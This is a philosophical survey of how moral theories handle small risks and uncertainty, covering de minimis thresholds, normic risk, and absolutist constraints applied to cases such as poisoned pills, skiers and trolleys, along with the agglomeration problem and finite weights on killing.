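Without a threshold, how outcomes are divided makes no difference, because ten chances of one in 10 million add up to one in a million. With a threshold, the theorist needs a rule for dividing outcomes. She might treat two outcomes as the same if they are equally bad. This groups the ten poisonings together and forbids you to hand over a pill. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. No two of these outcomes are equally bad, so each counts separately, with a probability of one in 10 million, and you may ignore them all. The theory now permits you to hand over a pill, even though the expected number of deaths has risen from 10 in 10 million to 55 in 10 million.

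Or she might divide outcomes as finely as possible, since a finer description contains more information. But then each painkiller needs its own outcome too. That makes 10 million outcomes, each with a probability of one in 10 million, which is below the threshold. Ignoring them all leaves no probability to scale up, so the expected value of handing over a pill is undefined. Smith shows that if possibilities can always be divided further, the same can happen to any act, because every act has a division in which each outcome is improbable enough to ignore. For example, you could divide the outcomes of the drive by the exact moment you reach the pharmacy.

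Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that thresholds of this kind do not belong in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that either a threshold implies that people should ignore risks nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or ordinary people with limited information cannot use it. The pile shows how even a certain death could be ignored, since it can always be divided into enough different ways of dying to make each one improbable. They defended this criticism in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) against Aven and Seif, who think the principle is useful for handling risk in practice.

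### A threshold based on odds

Lee-Stronach foresaw that a fixed probability threshold might eliminate every outcome. He therefore compares each outcome with the most probable outcome of the same act, and drops it only if it is sufficiently less probable. The most probable outcome always remains, so an act always has an expected value. If every pill in the pile has its own outcome, the outcomes are all equally probable, so none is dropped, and the ten poisoned pills make it wrong to hand over a pill from the pile.

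The verdict still depends on how you divide the outcomes. If you group the painkillers into one outcome but list the poisoned pills separately, each poisoning is about 10 million times less probable than a cure, and you may ignore all ten. Suppose instead that you group the poisonings, with a total probability of one in a million, and divide each painkiller into ten outcomes according to which of ten glasses of water your friend drinks with it. Each of those outcomes has a probability of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the probability of poisoning. Under Lee-Stronach's example threshold of 1:99, you would drop every outcome in which your friend survives, so the theory would treat handing over a pill as certain to kill your friend.

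Nobody would describe the choice that way, but more natural cases cause trouble too. Barrington imagines a commander who has an absolute duty not to kill civilians and wants to test a missile. Suppose the missile has a 0.002 probability of malfunctioning and killing civilians, and a 0.998 probability of working. If the threshold is a ratio of 0.003, he may ignore the malfunction, because 0.002 divided by 0.998 is about 0.002. Now suppose that if the test succeeds, he will also win one of two equally likely prizes. Each successful outcome now has a probability of 0.499, so the ratio is 0.002 divided by 0.499, or about 0.004, and he may not test the missile. Adding the prizes makes the test wrong, even though it makes the test more attractive and no more dangerous.

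Lee-Stronach answers that a moral theory has to specify which risks matter. His official should consider the risks separately if she wants to avoid putting an unfair burden on particular people, such as children who are out at weekends, but she should consider the total if the danger falls on everyone equally, as with a nuclear accident. This deals sensibly with the pile, since you care whether your friend dies, not which pill kills him. But then the priority of lives over headaches does not determine what you may do until the theorist has also decided how to group the deaths.

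### How much explanation an outcome would need

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, brought into decision theory a concept of risk that does not depend on probability. On this "normic" account, the more abnormal an outcome would be, the lower its risk, and an outcome is more abnormal the more explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a working car killed someone on a short trip, that would need an explanation, such as a sudden blackout or a person running into the road. But if you picked a pill at random from a pile and it turned out to be poisoned, there would be nothing to explain, because any pill was as likely to come up as any other.

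Smith therefore ignores an outcome only if it is sufficiently abnormal, and weighs the rest by their ordinary probabilities. On this view, you may drive to the pharmacy, but you may not hand over a pill from the pile, however large the pile is.

| Choice | Probability of a death | Threshold of 1 in 5 million | Normic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the pharmacy | 1 in 10 million | Permitted | Permitted |
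| Pill from 10 million, one poisoned | 1 in 10 million | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pill from 10 million, ten poisoned | 1 in a million | Depends on the division | Forbidden |
| Pill from a billion, one poisoned | 1 in a billion | Permitted | Forbidden |

Smith uses the case of someone who spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection to explain why, on the normic account, dividing the outcomes no longer makes the risk disappear. Suppose the probability of infection is 0.8. Divided over 3,600 seconds, that is about one chance in 4,500 for each second. Someone who ignored the risk in every second would have ignored the whole risk of infection. But an infection in the first second would need no more explanation than an infection at some point in the hour, so on the normic account the risk in that second is no smaller than the risk over the hour.

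In the formal version, the most normal outcomes have an abnormality of 0 and more abnormal ones have higher numbers. The abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the numbers for X and Y. One of an act's outcomes has to happen, so at least one has an abnormality of 0 and the threshold can never eliminate them all. Dividing an outcome can change a verdict, because one part may be more abnormal than another, but Smith proves that division always reaches a point where dividing further changes nothing.

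The account also lets Smith answer a common argument for the continuity axiom. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death in return for $10. Katie Steele and Stefánsson point out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries some chance of death. Smith denies that the choices are alike, because being hit by a car while crossing carefully would need an explanation and losing a lottery would not.

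But the difference between the drive and the pile is hard to accept in some cases. Suppose you can either drive to the pharmacy or give your friend a pill from a pile of a billion, one of which is poisoned. The drive is a hundred times more likely to kill somebody, yet Smith's theory permits the drive and forbids the pill. It would also forbid treating a headache with a drug if a known share of the doses, however small, was contaminated at random. For risks like these, using normic risk brings back the zero tolerance that the threshold was supposed to remove.

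The opposite problem is that an outcome can be abnormal and still quite probable, so the theory may allow people to ignore a large chance of a death. Smith calls this troubling and leaves it for another occasion, though he suggests setting a stricter threshold when the stakes are high and repeats that people never have to ignore a risk.

### Ignoring what is abnormal but serious

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections that Stefánsson and Lundgren raised to the normic version. The first applies to any theory that ignores small risks. Suppose two routes to the pharmacy differ only in that one has an extra danger abnormal enough to ignore. The routes then tie, so you may take the more dangerous one for no reason. Smith considers accepting this, but he also suggests that if two acts tie when the ignored outcomes are left out, you should compare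 them again with every outcome included.

The second objection is that some abnormal dangers are easy to guard against. Diabetes and Addison's disease are abnormal but treatable, and doctors should not ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone planning a trip abroad may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease if he has no symptoms and knows of no tick bite. If he finds a bite, his having the disease would need less explanation, and he may have to take it into account.

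The third objection is that the theory might leave out the cases that matter most. High levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than low levels. Smith answers that a high reading does not need explaining just because we know the average level is low, though it would if the materials had already passed a thorough test. He agrees that his theory can leave out extremely severe outcomes, but he thinks it should. He takes an example from Balfour (2021), in which you are choosing between two grocery shops. The route to the first runs near some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance that you will hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. If you included this possibility, it might outweigh the distance and the prices, and you would go to the farther, more expensive shop.

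The example is persuasive because the war would need a long chain of unlikely events. Barrington describes a car with a device that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if the driver hit anyone. The risk of a fatal accident in an ordinary car may be small enough to ignore, but a driver with this device should probably stay home from work. Yet if she ignores outcomes in which she hits someone, the two cars count as equally safe. Under Smith's tie-breaking rule, she should choose the ordinary car if she has both. But if she has only the nuclear car, driving and staying at home are not tied, so she may drive. To avoid this, Smith would have to set the threshold low enough to count an accident in the nuclear car but high enough to ignore the chain of events on the way to the shop.

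### What else disappears with an ignored outcome

Barrington grants that a theorist can avoid the problem of division by considering the total probability that an act will violate a duty, rather than the probability of each way it might do so. But he thinks other problems would remain. In one of his cases, a clinician may ignore any risk of killing a patient below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. A chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and raises that risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. Both risks fall below the threshold, so she may inject the pink dose.

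Under Smith's tie-breaking rule, the clinician should use the ordinary vaccine if the options are otherwise equal. But if the patient slightly prefers the deadlier injection because it is pink, there is no tie to break, and she may give it to him.

She could instead set the threshold between the two risks, at one in 50 million, so that only the pink dose counts as dangerous. Then a blue vaccine arrives with a risk of one in a billion. To choose it over the ordinary vaccine, she has to lower the threshold again, to somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The ordinary vaccine then counts as dangerous too, so it goes from ranking above no vaccine to ranking below it, but adding another option should not reverse the order of two existing ones.

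Ignoring an outcome also distorts choices about other things that depend on it. Suppose you have promised not to play the trumpet while your housemate is at home. He sleeps at home on one randomly chosen night a year, so the probability that he is there tonight is 1 in 365, and you may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 350. A billionaire friend offers you a trumpet that comes with a bet. The friend pays you a billion dollars if the housemate is at home, and you owe the friend a penny if not. If you ignore the possibility that the housemate is at home, the bet looks like a certain loss of a penny, and you should choose a trumpet without it. If you take the possibility into account, you recognize the bet's value, but you also recognize the risk of breaking your promise and are not allowed to play at all. No threshold therefore lets you both play and take the bet.

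This example does not affect normic risk, because it would need no explanation if tonight turned out to be the randomly chosen night. But for the same reason, Smith's theory would have forbidden you to play in the first place.

### Rounding the expected violation

In *Absolutist AI* (2023), which recommends absolute constraints for AI systems, Barrington instead proposes keeping every outcome and rounding the result. The agent works out how much each act can be expected to violate a duty, counting two killings as twice as serious as one. She rounds this figure to the nearest multiple of some unit, which depends on the situation. She then chooses the act with the smallest rounded violation and settles ties by ordinary, unrounded expected value.

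Suppose the unit is a millionth of a killing. The drive to the pharmacy has an expected violation of a tenth of a unit, which rounds to zero. Handing over a pill from the pile with one poisoned pill has the same expected violation. If ten are poisoned, the expected violation is one unit, so the theory forbids handing one over. How you divide the outcomes makes no difference, because you add them up before rounding. If the ten poisoned pills would kill one person, two people, and so on up to ten, the expected violation is five and a half units, so the theory forbids that too.

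The severity of an outcome now also matters. If the nuclear car has one chance in 10 million of killing eight billion people, the expected number of killings is 800, and the driver must stay at home. But the proposal then helps less with the grocery shop case. If the trip to the first shop had one chance in a quadrillion of starting a war that killed eight billion, its expected violation would be eight units, and under the theory you would have to go to the other shop if that route were safe. Barrington could reply that the deaths in a war would not be killings by the driver.

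Once the risk of the drive rounds to zero, you compare driving with staying at home by their ordinary value, in which a death has a finite weight. If a death is as bad as a million headaches, the drive's risk is a tenth as bad as your friend's headache, and you should go. If a death is worse than 10 million headaches, you should stay. So the theory needs both an absolute rule and the kind of finite weight that absolutists wanted to avoid. Barrington sees rounding as an advantage when every option is dangerous. If one act has a very slightly higher risk of killing than another but would cure billions of headaches, a purely lexical theory forbids it. With rounding, the two risks usually count as equal, so you should choose the act that cures the headaches. But if the two risks fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the riskier act is forbidden however many headaches it would cure.

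Barrington accepts that agents who follow such a rule do not maximize expected value. They also violate the sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom, according to which you ought to do something if you ought to do it whether or not some condition holds. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is the first, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He should not pull the trigger if he knows that the first chamber is loaded, because he would be killing Amber, or if he knows that it is not, because he would frighten her for nothing. But he does not know, and if a 1 per cent risk of killing her rounds to zero, the chance of saving many lives makes pulling the trigger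 the better act.

Barrington also recognizes that rounding each act's risk separately would let someone replace one certain killing with a long series of acts whose risks each round to zero. He suggests rounding more finely for an agent who has already taken some of the risk, so that what she may do next depends on what she has done before.

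## Shooting two skiers who may be innocent

Before Barrington, Jackson and Smith (2006) used the fact that small risks, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a near-certain killing to object to absolute constraints in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. (This is Michael Smith, not the Martin Smith who wrote about the pills.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their example. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten innocent people, and you can save each group only by shooting its skier dead. You believe that you ought to kill a would-be murderer to save his victims, but that you must never kill someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. You can't tell whether the skiers are trying to kill people or have no idea what they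 are about to do.

Some absolutists would reject this constraint. Huemer points out that Anscombe and Nozick, among others, did not think it always wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens other people's lives. But the objection applies to any absolute constraint that an agent might break without knowing it.

### Any risk, only certainty, or a threshold

How likely must it be that a skier is innocent before the constraint forbids you to shoot him? Huemer considers three answers:

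- **Any risk forbids the act.** You may not shoot unless you are certain that the skier is guilty. By the same standard, an absolute rule against breaking promises would forbid nearly everything, since almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten.
- **Only certainty forbids the act.** You may shoot a skier who is 99 per cent likely to be innocent, if enough lives are at stake. Since people are almost never certain of anything, the constraint would hardly ever apply.
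- **A risk threshold.** You may not shoot if the probability of innocence is above some fixed figure, however many people you would save. Below that figure, a large enough benefit can justify the shot.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney rules out a fourth answer, that you may shoot if the skier is in fact guilty. You couldn't follow that rule on the mountain, because you don't know whether he is guilty.

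Most of the debate is about thresholds. They resemble the de minimis thresholds that let you drive to the pharmacy, but the risks here are far too large to ignore. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and each skier has a 0.04 chance of being innocent, whatever is true of the other. You may shoot either one, because 0.04 is below 0.05. If you shoot both, the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

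1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

which is above the threshold. So the theory permits each shot and forbids the pair. In general, two independent risks of p combine into a risk of 2p − p². With a threshold of 0.05, two skiers cause trouble if p is between about 0.025 and 0.05. Smaller risks only need more skiers. If each has one chance in a thousand of being innocent, the theory allows you to shoot 51 of them but not 52.

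Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, after the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. An absolutist may reply that you should judge each shot separately, not the pair. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a risk of 0.0784, so the threshold forbids it. On this view, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, although the same people die either way.

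### Two rights and two wrongs

Huemer turns the complaint into a principle, Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The "whether or not" clauses are there for cases like Susan's. Susan, who works for a bomb squad, can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but if she cuts both, it will explode. The principle doesn't imply that she may cut both, because she may not cut the red wire if she cuts the blue one. The skiers are different, since shooting one doesn't change what happens if you shoot the other.

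The companion principle, Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right, applies to theories that give lexical priority to producing something good. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser benefits could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines someone who accepts this view and has $20,000 to give away. She can help many poor people, or she can give $10,000 each to two struggling artists who will otherwise give up art. Each artist has a 0.04 chance of producing a masterpiece if she helps, and the threshold is again 0.05. On her view, either gift alone is a mistake, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the two gifts together have a 0.0784 chance of producing a masterpiece, so she ought to make both. So the problem also affects consequentialists who put one kind of good ahead of any quantity of another.

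Huemer's main example is criminal punishment, because few people would dispute that knowingly punishing the innocent is wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. This is a far stricter standard than any real court applies. After a million convictions, about 50 innocent people will have gone to prison, and it is practically certain that at least one has. To keep the total risk below 0.05, courts could convict only people whose probability of innocence was about one in 20 million. So if the threshold applies to the whole system, an absolute rule against punishing the innocent forbids almost any system of criminal justice in a large society.

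Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. As Huemer understands him, Hawley denies that the acts are independent. You may shoot either skier, but once you have shot one, you have used up most of the risk you are allowed, and you may not shoot the other. Barrington's idea of rounding more finely for an agent who has already taken risks works in a similar way. Huemer objects that this view has unattractive results for juries. If the risks that other people have taken count against a juror, the standard of proof must rise with every trial in the country. If only her own past risks count, a juror who once helped to convict a man with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent may need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same case. The view is no more attractive in the skier case, where it tells you to let ten people die because you have just saved ten others.

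### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) proposed applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. On their view, constraints come from the claims that particular people have against us. Either skier can object to being shot if he is too likely to be innocent, but no one is made up of both skiers, so no one can object to the combined risk of 0.0784. You may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. The view also permits criminal trials, since a system that is certain to convict some innocent people may still impose only a small risk on each defendant.

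The problem comes back if the same person faces several risks. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) imagines someone who realizes that he may not shoot at Mary with a six-chamber revolver loaded with four bullets, and who then asks whether he may instead fire six such revolvers at her, each loaded with one. The chance of killing her is 4/6, or 0.667, with the single gun and 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 0.665, with the six, so obviously he may not do that either. A defender of a threshold therefore can't assess each gun separately. But if she combines the risks to Mary, she has to explain why nobody combines the risks to the skiers. Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, and Huemer both press this point, though Huemer grants that such cases are rarer than those in which the risks fall on different people.

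He thinks the view has a worse consequence, which he illustrates with Joe, a soldier fighting a just war. Joe can choose among three tactics, each of which is sure to end the war and save far more people than it kills. Suppose that nobody may impose a more than 10 per cent risk of violating any one person's rights, and that killing a non-combatant violates his rights.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected number of innocent people killed | Verdict |
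|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all non-combatants or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities, each with a million non-combatants, and destroy it | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

If Joe can choose only between shooting the brother and destroying a city, he has to destroy the city. Tenenbaum gives a similar case on a smaller scale. You want to drive to a shop to buy running shoes, but your car contains a virus that will escape if you drive. At any moment exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to it, and the virus will travel until it finds and kills someone vulnerable. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, but somebody will almost certainly die, so you may not drive to the shop.

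Tenenbaum's explanation is that when the risk comes true, there is a particular victim with a particular complaint, and you knew there would be one. A defender could rule out the virus and the computer by adding a limit on the total risk, but such a limit is what made it wrong to shoot both skiers.

### Why 0.05 and not 0.06

Even if thresholds never gave conflicting verdicts, someone would still have to explain where they come from. Portmore and, in their later paper, Jackson and Smith complain that any figure is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from a very hard to reject principle, that we shouldn't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays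 $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. It would be hard to justify choosing the heads ticket.

Tarsney applies this to a promise. You have tickets to a big game this afternoon, but you vaguely remember telling your friend Petunia that you would help her paint her house today, and you can't reach her to check. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Following a model in the article by Colyvan and colleagues, Tarsney gives keeping a promise a value of plus infinity and breaking one a value of minus infinity. If it is exactly as likely as not that you promised, the values are:

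| | You promised (0.5) | You did not promise (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only an even chance of being worth that much. Each option has an even chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth +∞. So painting dominates, and you must paint. If the probability that you promised falls to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 0.49 chance. Neither option then dominates, so this principle allows you to go to the game. The threshold is therefore 0.5, which some Catholic theologians defended under the name probabiliorism. The threshold can be lower if you are unsure how much you would enjoy the game. For example, it drops to 0.4 if there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and make you miserable.

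The values hardly need to be infinite, because dominance depends only on their order. Tarsney gets the same result with 9,001 for keeping the promise and −9,001 for breaking it. But he does need keeping the promise to be better than anything the game could offer. If keeping it were worth only 5, the same as an afternoon's painting, the game would always have some chance of being better, and painting would dominate only if you were certain that you had promised. This assumption is easier to accept for promises than for killing. Everyone refrains from killing innocent strangers all day long, and it would be odd to count that as infinitely good. Tarsney argues that it would be enough to assume either that doing your duty is very good or that violating it is very bad, if you were sufficiently uncertain about the value of everything else at stake, and that the threshold could then be close to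 zero.

Tarsney also admits that a threshold of 0.5 is far too lax for serious wrongs. A judge should not sentence a defendant who has a 0.49 chance of being innocent. He therefore treats his result as a minimum, which absolutists can make stricter for other reasons. But he sees that if the threshold depends on how serious the wrong is, the theory starts to look like one that multiplies seriousness by probability, as consequentialists do.

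Tarsney deals with agglomeration through a principle he calls Minimalism. You assess each simple choice by its own risks, and a combination of choices is permissible if its parts are. He thinks this fits deontology, which forbids you to tell a lie now even if it would save you from telling five later. If you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, even with one bullet, because you still decide separately about each man. Tarsney compares this to a device with four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, another does both and the last does neither. Although you press only one button, you decide both whether to lie and whether to steal.

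Suppose, however, that you can't shoot the skiers separately. You can kill both with one bullet or leave them both alone. You then have only one choice, and its risk of 0.0784 exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so you may not shoot. This means you may kill both with one bullet only if you also had the option of killing just one. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive" but accepts it because he thinks an absolutist will have to accept something at least as bad.

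### Rules about acts instead of probabilities

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists were wrong to agree to multiply anything by a probability. He calls this the multiplicative model, and he counts thresholds that vary with the seriousness of the wrong as a version of it. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to bring about as much of some value as possible. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that an act with one chance in ten of being a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

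On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to types of intentional act, and a change in risk can change the type of act. There might be one rule against killing, another against endangering someone's life except for a very significant good, and a third that lets you impose trivial risks for small benefits. Whether an act counts as endangering need not depend on probability alone. Tenenbaum imagines a man who drives so badly, and shoots so much worse, that a passenger in his car is more likely to die than someone he fires at from ten metres, yet only the shooting counts as endangering. "Endangering" is also vague, so there is no exact point at which an act starts to qualify. If you may not fire at an attacker because you would probably hit a bystander, aiming a millimetre further away from her doesn't make it permissible. This view offers an answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it requires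 giving up the continuity axiom.

For cases like the skiers, Tenenbaum makes permission to kill depend on knowledge instead of probability. You may kill someone in defence if and only if you know that he is a culpable attacker. If you know this about each skier, you may shoot both. If a 0.04 chance of innocence means that you don't know it, you may shoot neither. The risks of the two shootings are not added together, so shooting both is no worse than the individual shootings.

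What you should do seems to depend on the stakes as well as on what you know. Tenenbaum describes a man who charges children to pet his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. He then learns that one little girl has an allergy so severe that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. He should now turn her away, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. Tenenbaum answers that when so much is at stake, the man may no longer know that it won't spit. Tenenbaum's theory needs the claim that knowledge depends on the stakes, or a substitute for it, but philosophers disagree about whether that claim is true.

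Tenenbaum admits that a form of agglomeration remains. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is a culpable attacker, and also know that in a long enough war he will kill somebody innocent by mistake. Each shot is permissible, but it seems that going to war is not. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if every act in it is permissible. Suppose a colleague whom you can't identify is allergic to dogs, and would fall seriously ill only if she were trapped with yours in a broken lift. You may bring the dog to work and ride up to your desk with it. But if you become the lift operator and ride up and down with the dog all day, an accident becomes likely. You may not do this, even though each trip is as safe as before. However, Tenenbaum thinks that setting up a criminal justice system is a different kind of act from conducting a trial, so a different rule may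 apply to it and permit it.

This amounts to rejecting Huemer's Two Rights principle, and the lift is a good example against it. But the verdict on the lift is easy to accept because you lose little by leaving the dog at home. If 50 skiers come down the mountain and you know that each is a murderer, then ten people will die for each one you let go, and the last shot is no riskier than the first. A theorist who says that the series of shots is wrong has to let people die whom she would be permitted to save.

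### What putting the constraint into the outcome changes

The trouble so far doesn't come from treating a wrongful killing as a bad outcome, since Kant or Anscombe would also have to choose among Huemer's three answers. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the conflict over the pair affects any theory that absolutely forbids an act because of its own risks, without comparing it to the alternatives. If such a theory permits some risks and forbids others, it must set a fixed limit, and smaller risks can always add up to more than that. These theories also don't rank the options when all of them exceed the limit. If you must take either a 6 or a 90 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, a 5 per cent limit forbids both and doesn't favour the smaller.

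Theories that rank acts by expected value avoid both problems. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as a loss of w lives and killing a murderer counts as no loss. Shooting one skier saves ten lives at an expected loss of 0.04w, so you should shoot if w is less than 250. Shooting both saves 20 lives at an expected loss of 0.08w, so the threshold is the same. The verdict on the pair always matches the verdict on each shot. Huemer recommends this solution, but it requires giving up absolutism.

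Assigning minus infinity to killing an innocent person also creates ties, like those Smith found among the doctor's drugs. Shooting one skier has the same expected value as shooting both, and so does leaving them alone if that carries any risk of killing someone innocent. Lexicographic expected value breaks these ties, but it forbids shooting either skier, however unlikely they are to be innocent, as long as leaving them alone carries less risk of killing an innocent person.

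A consequentialist can also make a constraint absolute with finite numbers. Suppose that killing an innocent person is worth −1,000 and that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total. Then no number of lives can justify a certain killing, though enough of them can justify any risk below 10 per cent. Now suppose that each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and that saving the first ten people is worth 50, the next ten 25, and so on. Shooting one skier is worth 50 − 40 = 10, so you should do it. Shooting both is worth 75 − 80 = −5, so you should not.

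| Theory | May you shoot one skier? | May you shoot both, with two bullets? | May you shoot both, if it is both or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical pair | No | No | No |
| Threshold of 0.05 on the total risk | Yes | No | No |
| Threshold of 0.05 on the risk to each person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimalism, with a threshold of 0.05 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finite weight below 250 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
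| Limited value for saving lives | Yes | No | No |

The theory with limited value gives the same answers as the threshold on total risk, but it doesn't break Huemer's principle. Once you have shot one skier, saving the other group is worth only 25, so it isn't true that you may shoot each skier whether or not you shoot the other. But the theory implies that ten people matter half as much because you have already rescued ten others. Smith raised the same objection to the view that headaches count for less as they multiply. Lee-Stronach defends the idea by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong to achieve it. That might explain why lives saved by murder count for less, but not why the second ten people count for less than the first ten.

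Tarsney thinks that the skiers are a symptom of a problem for anyone who sometimes permits a risk of killing an innocent person and never permits a certain killing. He shows this with a chain of cases:

1. An agent may take a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people.
2. A thousand agents may each do this separately, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die.
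3. One agent may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do all thousand acts at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. She may press a master button that does the same as all the others.
6. She may press the master button if it is the only one.
7. She may press it if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. She may press it if she knows their names.

The last step permits her to kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. Tarsney finds every step hard to deny. A finite weight w gives no reason to stop at any step, because taking the first risk and killing the ten are both right if w is less than 1,000. A lexical theorist rejects the first step and has to let the ten people die. If saving lives has limited value, as in the example above, the agent has to stop during the third step. Each risk has a disvalue of 10 and the rescues are worth 50,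 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so she may save three groups in her lifetime but not a fourth. Tarsney stops at the sixth step. On his view, the agent may use the master button only while the thousand separate buttons are also available.

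## One killing against a million lives

Tarsney chose the last step of his chain, killing ten people to save 10,000, as something that no absolutist could accept. But many people who would never let the surgeon operate are unsure about cases with numbers that high. Suppose that killing one innocent person is certain to stop an epidemic that would otherwise kill a million. A theorist who wants to account for the constraint through the badness of outcomes has to decide whether the badness of the killing should outweigh even a million deaths.

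If a killing is worth minus infinity, or comes first in a lexical pair, you must let the million die. If it is as bad as 1,000 deaths, killing is worth −1,000 and refraining −1,000,000, so you must kill. A consequentialist can also keep the killing finitely bad and cap the value of saving lives, as one of the theories applied to the skiers does. If a killing is worth −1,000 and the cap is 100, killing the one is worth at most −900 and refraining is worth 0, so you must refrain.

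Seth Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives a reason to resist the view that we can't assign weights to killing and saving because they cannot be compared at all. Lazar, a deontologist who wants his fellow deontologists to have a theory of risky choice, imagines that you can save a national park from mining only by setting off a bomb. If the bomb is sure to kill an innocent person, you might think that the life and the beauty of the park are incomparable, so that neither matters more and they do not matter equally. But if the bomb has only a minute chance of killing anyone, it is natural to say that the park matters more than the risk. As the chance rises, perhaps the risk and the park matter about equally at some point, and then a killing that is certain matters more than the park. Or perhaps that point never comes, and the park outweighs even a killing that is certain. In both cases, the killing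 and the park can be compared.

Lazar's argument is a problem for anyone who calls killing incomparable with other things but still takes small risks of it. It doesn't show that enough good can outweigh a killing that is certain to happen, because a theorist who caps how much good can count in favor of killing also accepts small risks and still refuses to kill.

### A killing as bad as 1,000 deaths

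As in the surgeon's case, a finite weight works much like the threshold in threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a weight of 1,000 a natural way to model a constraint that gives way when 1,000 lives are at stake.

The weight also gives sensible verdicts when the agent can't be sure that she will kill anyone. Suppose a marksman can stop a gunman from murdering five people, but her shot might hit a bystander. If the chance of killing the bystander is 0.4 per cent, the expected badness of the killing equals that of four deaths, so she should fire. If the chance is 0.6 per cent, it equals that of six deaths, so she should not. The weight therefore avoids both the excessive caution of lexical rankings and the agglomeration problem.

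The heavy weight suits deliberate killing much better than accidental killing, though. The drive to the pharmacy had one chance in 10 million of killing somebody. If that death counted as 1,000 deaths, and a death is as bad as a million headaches, the risk would be as bad as 100 headaches, and it would be wrong to make the trip to relieve one.

With a constant weight on killing, the ratio of lives saved to lives taken determines the verdict in every case. If each killing counts as 1,000 deaths, you must kill one person to save 1,001. You must also kill 999 people to save a million, since −999,000 is better than −1,000,000. A constant weight also makes killing past the threshold required, never merely optional.

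Lazar doubts that any single scale of value can deliver such options, and he uses three trolley cases to explain why:

- You may turn a trolley away from ten people onto two.
- If one trolley threatens ten people, another threatens your son, and you can stop only one, you may save your son.
- You may not turn a trolley away from your son onto two people.

If all reasons are weighed on a single scale, the first judgment implies that saving ten matters at least as much as not killing two. The second implies that saving your son matters at least as much as saving ten. So saving your son should matter at least as much as not killing two, which contradicts the third judgment. Agent-relative value doesn't help, because all three rankings are yours. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. Saving ten strangers can justify killing two without requiring you to neglect your son. Similarly,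 a threshold deontologist could say that saving 1,500 lives justifies a killing but does not require it. She would then have to give up the idea that you must always bring about the best outcome, and therefore give up consequentialism as it is defined in this dispute.

### Why 1,000 and not 999?

Nothing about killing seems to justify a weight of 1,000 rather than 999 or 5,000. Portmore made this objection to risk thresholds, as did Jackson and Smith, and it applies to weights as well.

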